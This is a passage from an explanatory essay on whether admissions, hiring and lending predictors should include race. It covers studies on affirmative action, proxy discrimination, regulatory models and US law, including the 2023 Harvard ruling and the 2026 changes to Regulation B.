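The predictor was trained to predict admission, not college grades, and the university had made those decisions when it could still consider race. Under-represented minorities were 16% of the applicants in the fourth year but 51% of those admitted. With race as an input, the predictor could reproduce whatever preference the university had shown, and removing race took away most of that information. Its forecast therefore mixed a judgement of applicants' promise with a preference about the make-up of the class. Kleinberg and colleagues want to separate the two, using the predictor to estimate promise and the cutoffs to apply the preference. The study is a good guide to what may happen when a college has to remove race from this kind of ranking tool, but it doesn't show that race helps to predict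 who will do well.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the ranking depended on chance. They retrained the predictor 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data, and at most 9% of applicants consistently landed in the top fifth, compared with 20% if chance had played no part. Switching between the versions with and without race made individual results about 70% more arbitrary than resampling alone. Many applicants near the line could move in or out of the top fifth for reasons unrelated to race.

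Hiring data have a similar problem because whether someone gets a job depends partly on the employer's taste. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied how a Fortune 500 company chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their predictors estimated the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive an offer and accept it. A conventional predictor selected the applicants with the highest estimated chance. An exploring predictor added a bonus for applicants whose chances were uncertain, often because the firm had seen few people like them. Interviewing these applicants gives the firm data that improve its later choices.

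| Selection method | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9% | 10% |
| Conventional predictor, race-aware | 4% | 32% |
| Exploring predictor, race-aware | 24% | 27% |
| Exploring predictor, race-blind | 14% | slightly lower than with race |
| Conventional predictor, race-aware, with quotas | close to the share of applicants | about 10% |

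The hiring rates for the predictors are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the predictors selected. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from similar applicants who were interviewed.

Removing race and gender from the exploring predictor cut the black and Hispanic share of those selected from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and lowered the hiring rate only modestly. But race had affected both the predictor's forecast and its bonus. Asian applicants made up 57% of the pool, so when race was an input, the predictor counted them as a familiar group and gave them small bonuses. Without race and gender, it gave larger bonuses to Asian applicants and smaller ones to black and Hispanic applicants. The Asian share of those selected rose from 43% to 63%, while the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants also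 had relatively high hiring rates, which helped to hide any loss of accuracy. The experiment can't separate the effect on the forecast from the effect on the bonus, and Li and colleagues did not run a race-blind version of the conventional predictor, which had access to race and selected fewer black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

The version with quotas comes closest to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, because it uses a race-aware predictor and fills each group's share of the interviews with that group's highest-ranked applicants. Its poor hiring rate is weaker evidence against their recommendation than it looks, because the additional black and Hispanic candidates can account for very little of the drop. These groups made up at most 13% of applicants, so the quotas raised their share of interviews by no more than about 9 percentage points. Even if the firm hired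 none of the additional candidates, the rate would fall only from 32% to about 29%.

Li and colleagues blame the timing of the selections. The firm receives applications continuously, and they applied the quotas to each successive batch of 100 applicants. The predictor had to select about one black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even if a batch contained several strong ones or none. The 2018 theorem assumes that the planner sees the whole pool before choosing anyone. A college can do this after its application deadline, but an employer who hires all year cannot.

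## When might leaving race out be the better rule?

### What American law allows

Kleinberg and colleagues attached a condition to their advice in 2018: "absent legal constraints". In the United States such constraints cover most of the decisions that they discuss. A decision-maker can use race in the predictor, in the cutoffs, in both or in neither:

| | One cutoff for everyone | Group-specific cutoffs |
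|---|---|---|
| **Race-blind predictor** | The safest choice against a charge of disparate treatment | The planner can choose how many minority applicants to select, but may pick the wrong ones |
| **Race-aware predictor** | A minority group usually gains if the race-blind predictor underrated it, and loses if that predictor overrated it | The 2018 proposal: the planner chooses the number and picks the strongest applicants |

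Group-specific cutoffs face the most legal risk. When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, so the body must show a compelling public interest in doing so. In 2003 the Supreme Court let a law school consider race under this standard. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it ruled out the use of race in college admissions, as Liu and Molinari note in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024). American colleges can therefore no longer follow the advice of Kleinberg and colleagues, who used college admissions as their example.

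Lenders have even less room to use race, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act keeps it out of both their predictors and their cutoffs. The regulation that implements the act also used to recognise disparate impact, so a lender with a race-blind predictor had some reason to look for a version that turned away fewer minority applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change carries out executive orders on fair lending, as KPMG explains in *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

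The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups with poor access to credit. These programs were the closest thing in lending to a group-specific cutoff. The consumer-law organisation NCLC, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), expects them to almost disappear at for-profit lenders. Courts may still reject the Bureau's reading of the act, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

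Using race in the predictor may be easier to defend legally than using it in the cutoffs, at least for public bodies. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman made this case in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), before the Harvard ruling. She expects that a rule labelling white defendants high-risk from a score of 6 and black defendants from a score of 8 would face strict scrutiny and be struck down. But she thinks a predictor may lawfully have separate tracks for the two groups. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not black ones, for example, the predictor could count it only for white defendants. Although this treats the groups differently, it also treats them alike in that it judges everyone only on information relevant to them.

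Hellman relies on two kinds of case in which courts let officials use racial categories without strict scrutiny. In 2000 a federal court upheld the census question about race, because collecting information differs from acting on it. Another court allowed the police in Oneonta, New York, to search for black men after a victim described her attacker as black. The police were relying on the victim's description rather than on a belief about how black people behave. Hellman concludes that using race in a predictor escapes strict scrutiny if it affects people indirectly and the predictor doesn't generalise about a racial group. She warns that the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either kind of case.

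Her argument works better for some race-aware predictors than for others. A predictor that subtracts 0.3 from every minority applicant's expected grade average is generalising about a group. One that gives test scores less weight for minority applicants is easier to defend, and it is also the kind that can re-rank people. Even so, the analogies are loose. The census affects people only through later policies, while a risk score can keep a particular defendant in jail. A victim's description is evidence about one attacker, whereas the housing rule assesses each defendant using a pattern found among other people of the same race.

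### Pursuing equity with a single cutoff

If a college wants more minority students but has to use the same cutoff for everyone, Theorem 1 no longer applies. Its proof requires ranking minority applicants separately and filling their places from that ranking, which this college can't do. The college may therefore have a reason to make its predictor less accurate.

Suppose that 500 people apply for 100 places. The north district has 100 applicants, 60 of them from the minority, and the south has 400, of whom 40 are from the minority. In both districts and both groups, expected grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. A cutoff of 3.6 fills the places and admits 20 minority students. If the college adds half a point to every northern applicant's score and raises the cutoff to 3.7, it admits 30:

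| Policy | Minority students | Average expected grade of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictor, one cutoff | 20 | 3.80 |
| Bonus for the north, one cutoff | 30 | 3.75 |
| Accurate predictor, group-specific cutoffs | 30 | 3.79 |

The bonus makes the scores worse at predicting grades, but a planner who cares enough about equity will prefer them to accurate scores. It lowers expected grades about four times as much as group-specific cutoffs do. It also helps and hurts the wrong people, since eight more northerners from the majority get in and two southerners from the minority lose their places.

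More generally, suppose that the planner adds up expected grades and values each minority student as much as λ extra grade points. The best race-blind policy is then to rank applicants by

expected grade + λ × (probability of belonging to the minority, given the file).

With λ at 1, northern applicants get 0.6 points and southern applicants get 0.1, the half-point difference in the example. The college could keep an accurate forecast on record and add the second term afterwards, so equity need not distort the forecast. But if it ranks people by a single score, that score has to include both the forecast and the second term.

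Economists studied this problem before machine learning became common in admissions. Chan and Eyster showed in 2003 that banning group identity from admissions can lead colleges to rely on proxies in a way that makes admissions both less efficient and less equitable, as Liang, Lu and Mu report in *Algorithm Design* (2023). Fryer, Loury and Yuret analysed the economics of colour-blind affirmative action in 2008. A college can also make an input less precise instead of rewarding a proxy. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, grouped applicants' law school test scores into broad bands before passing them to the law school's admissions committee, to try to influence whom it chose.

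To learn how much of a bonus each district should get, a training program needs data on the race of past applicants, but not of new ones. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova call methods that use a protected trait in training but not in deciding "disparate learning processes". They proved that when other inputs correlate with the trait, these methods still treat the groups differently, but less openly. If the inputs reveal the trait imperfectly, the methods also discriminate among members of the same group. The methods generally lose more accuracy than separate cutoffs do for the same reduction in the gap between groups.

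*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example with gender. A program trained to select men and women at equal rates can do so by favouring people who study human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over people in machine learning. A woman in machine learning then loses because she entered a field dominated by men, and later applicants have a reason to avoid it. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova concluded that an institution that wants to treat groups differently should do so openly. Their argument against disguising group preferences is strong, but it doesn't help an institution that is banned from using open ones.

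### Firms that want to discriminate

In the 2018 paper, the planner builds the predictor and wants equity. A private employer or lender may not care about equity, and some would use race to keep people out. In the second half of *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator that oversees such firms. Honest firms value good work equally whoever does it, while discriminating firms value it less when a member of the disadvantaged group does it. The regulator can't tell which firms discriminate or which characteristics help to predict good work. It can only ban firms from using particular characteristics.

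As long as people make the decisions, banning only the use of race is not enough to prevent discrimination. Suppose a firm discounts the work of black employees by 20%. If it can't use race but can use addresses, it will discount everyone from a district where 60% of applicants are black by 12%, and everyone from a district where 10% are black by 2%. It then values an applicant from the first district with an expected output of 100 at 88, so it prefers an applicant from the second district with an expected output of 95, whom it values at 93.1.

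The regulator could ban addresses too, but honest firms may need them, for instance to predict who will cope with a night shift. Every characteristic the regulator allows can make honest firms' predictions more accurate, but it also gives discriminating firms another way to screen out black applicants. Rambachan and colleagues show that if discriminating firms' preferences are strong enough to change how they rank applicants, no single set of bans can eliminate discrimination. They note that the best policy resembles existing law, which combines a ban on disparate treatment with tests for disparate impact.

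Algorithms help the regulator because it can inspect them. Suppose each firm has to disclose its training data, its training procedure and the rule it uses to turn predictions into decisions. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict good work at that firm, allow those and ban the rest. In the model, this eliminates discrimination. Disclosing only the decision rule achieves nothing, because the regulator would see that a firm uses addresses but not whether addresses predict good work there.

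In their shorter 2020 article, Rambachan and colleagues summarise the result as letting firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome. The formal version, Proposition 9, also bans race. The two are consistent because the model assumes that race adds no information once a firm knows the other predictive characteristics. A firm would then use race only to hold black applicants to a higher standard. The model therefore gives a reason to ban race when it doesn't improve the forecast, but leaves open what a regulator should do when it does.

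The other assumptions are also demanding. One is that the regulator wants to stop discrimination but does not want affirmative action, which Rambachan and colleagues call a strong assumption. Others are that the regulator and firms agree on the outcome, that firms obey the bans in good faith, and that there are enough data to show exactly how each characteristic relates to the outcome. Few real audits would meet all of these conditions.

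Liang and colleagues allow race to be informative. In their model, too, a firm that wants only accuracy builds the algorithm. The regulator wants a low error rate in each group and a small gap between those rates. It can ban an input, and it can also coarsen the input or add random noise to it, differently for each group.

The value of race to this regulator depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or skewed. Suppose one rule makes the fewest possible errors on group 1, and another makes the fewest on group 2. The inputs are group-balanced if each rule has a lower error rate on its own group than on the other. This can happen when an input means different things in different groups. Frequent changes of address might be a good sign among rich borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among poor borrowers, who move because of evictions. The inputs are skewed if one group has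 the lower error rate under both rules, for example because hospitals keep better records of rich patients.

If the inputs are strictly group-balanced, a complete ban on group identity is never best for any such regulator. Suppose that a lender's race-blind predictor gets 20% of cases wrong for both white and black applicants, and that adding race cuts this to 10% for white applicants and 18% for black applicants. A regulator who cares only about the gap would prefer the ban to simply letting the lender use race. But the regulator can improve on both options by letting the lender use race and adding noise to white applicants' files until the lender gets 18% of those cases wrong too. Both groups then have lower error rates than under the ban, and the gap is still zero.

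This is an awkward defence of using race, because the regulator deliberately makes the forecasts for white applicants less accurate. A regulator who can't or won't do that may have good reason to prefer the ban. With skewed inputs, some regulators lose nothing from a ban even if they are free to add noise, such as one who cares only about the group with the higher error rate. The model also measures fairness by errors instead of by the number of minority applicants selected, so it doesn't directly test the advice that Kleinberg and colleagues give their equitable planner.

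Banning the use of race can also make other information less attractive. In another example by Liang and colleagues, half the people in each of two groups are qualified. A test identifies them perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. The error rate is 50% in both groups without the test, and 0% and 40% with it, so a regulator who wants equal error rates above all would drop the test. A regulator allowed to treat the groups differently could keep the test and make it less accurate for the first group only, bringing both rates to 40%. Liang and colleagues predicted that a national ban on affirmative action would give some universities more reason to drop admission tests.

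Finding out whether a real set of inputs is balanced requires data. Liu and Molinari developed a statistical test of whether excluding an input such as race is the best policy. The test accounts for the fact that a regulator sees only a sample of the population. Their methods can also test whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing algorithm is available, which is an issue that arises in disparate impact cases.

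### Is predicted merit the right basis for selection?

Even people who mean well and use a lawful predictor may pursue the wrong aim. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (2024), the economist Maximilian Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees who are likely to add most to its profits. Its algorithm predicts that some black employees will have to care for children or elderly relatives and so may be less available outside regular hours. As a result, they aren't promoted. The algorithm isn't biased by the usual definitions, because it predicts profits correctly. Kasy complains that most of these definitions serve the decision-maker, because they count unequal treatment as unfair only if it departs from what the decision-maker wants, such as profits or good grades.

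Kasy would instead judge a selection rule by how it affects people's lives, giving extra weight to those who are badly off. Suppose two minority applicants compete for a college place. One has an expected grade average of 3.4 and would earn $62,000 a year with the place and $60,000 without it. The other has an expected average of 3.1 and would earn $45,000 with it and $30,000 without it. The equitable planner of 2018 takes the first applicant because it selects by predicted performance within each group. On Kasy's approach, the second applicant has the stronger claim.

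His complaint is about which outcome to predict, so it isn't an argument against using race. He also criticises definitions under which a university would count as biased against white applicants for setting different cutoffs for different groups. The 2020 theory can accommodate much of what he wants. Rambachan and colleagues describe a version in which the outcome is how much admission changes a person's well-being. A planner could train a predictor of that change that uses race, then apply welfare weights that favour poorer applicants.

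The harder problem is estimating what admission does for people, because the planner has to compare similar applicants who did and did not get in. A college that strictly applies a cutoff has few such pairs, except near the cutoff. Someone also has to choose the weights, because they can't be estimated from data.

Other critics object to racial classification itself, whatever its results. American constitutional law comes close to this view. As Hellman explains, courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications even when a public body means to remedy past discrimination. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that made city contractors subcontract 30% of the value of their contracts to minority-owned businesses. In 1995 it described equal protection as a "personal right". On this view, a rejected applicant was entitled to a decision in which race played no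 part, even if the policy helps black applicants as a group.

Supporters of race-aware prediction can reply that blinding doesn't give people a decision unaffected by race. If a race-blind predictor gives an applicant a lower score because of her neighbours' race, she also has a complaint about how race affected her treatment. But someone who opposes racial classification can distinguish between using a person's race and failing to correct for its influence, and can accept some inaccuracy to avoid the first. A welfare calculation can estimate the resulting losses and show who bears them. It can't prove to someone who regards equal treatment as a right that those losses are too great, because that person doesn't think any gain in performance or diversity would justify violating the right.
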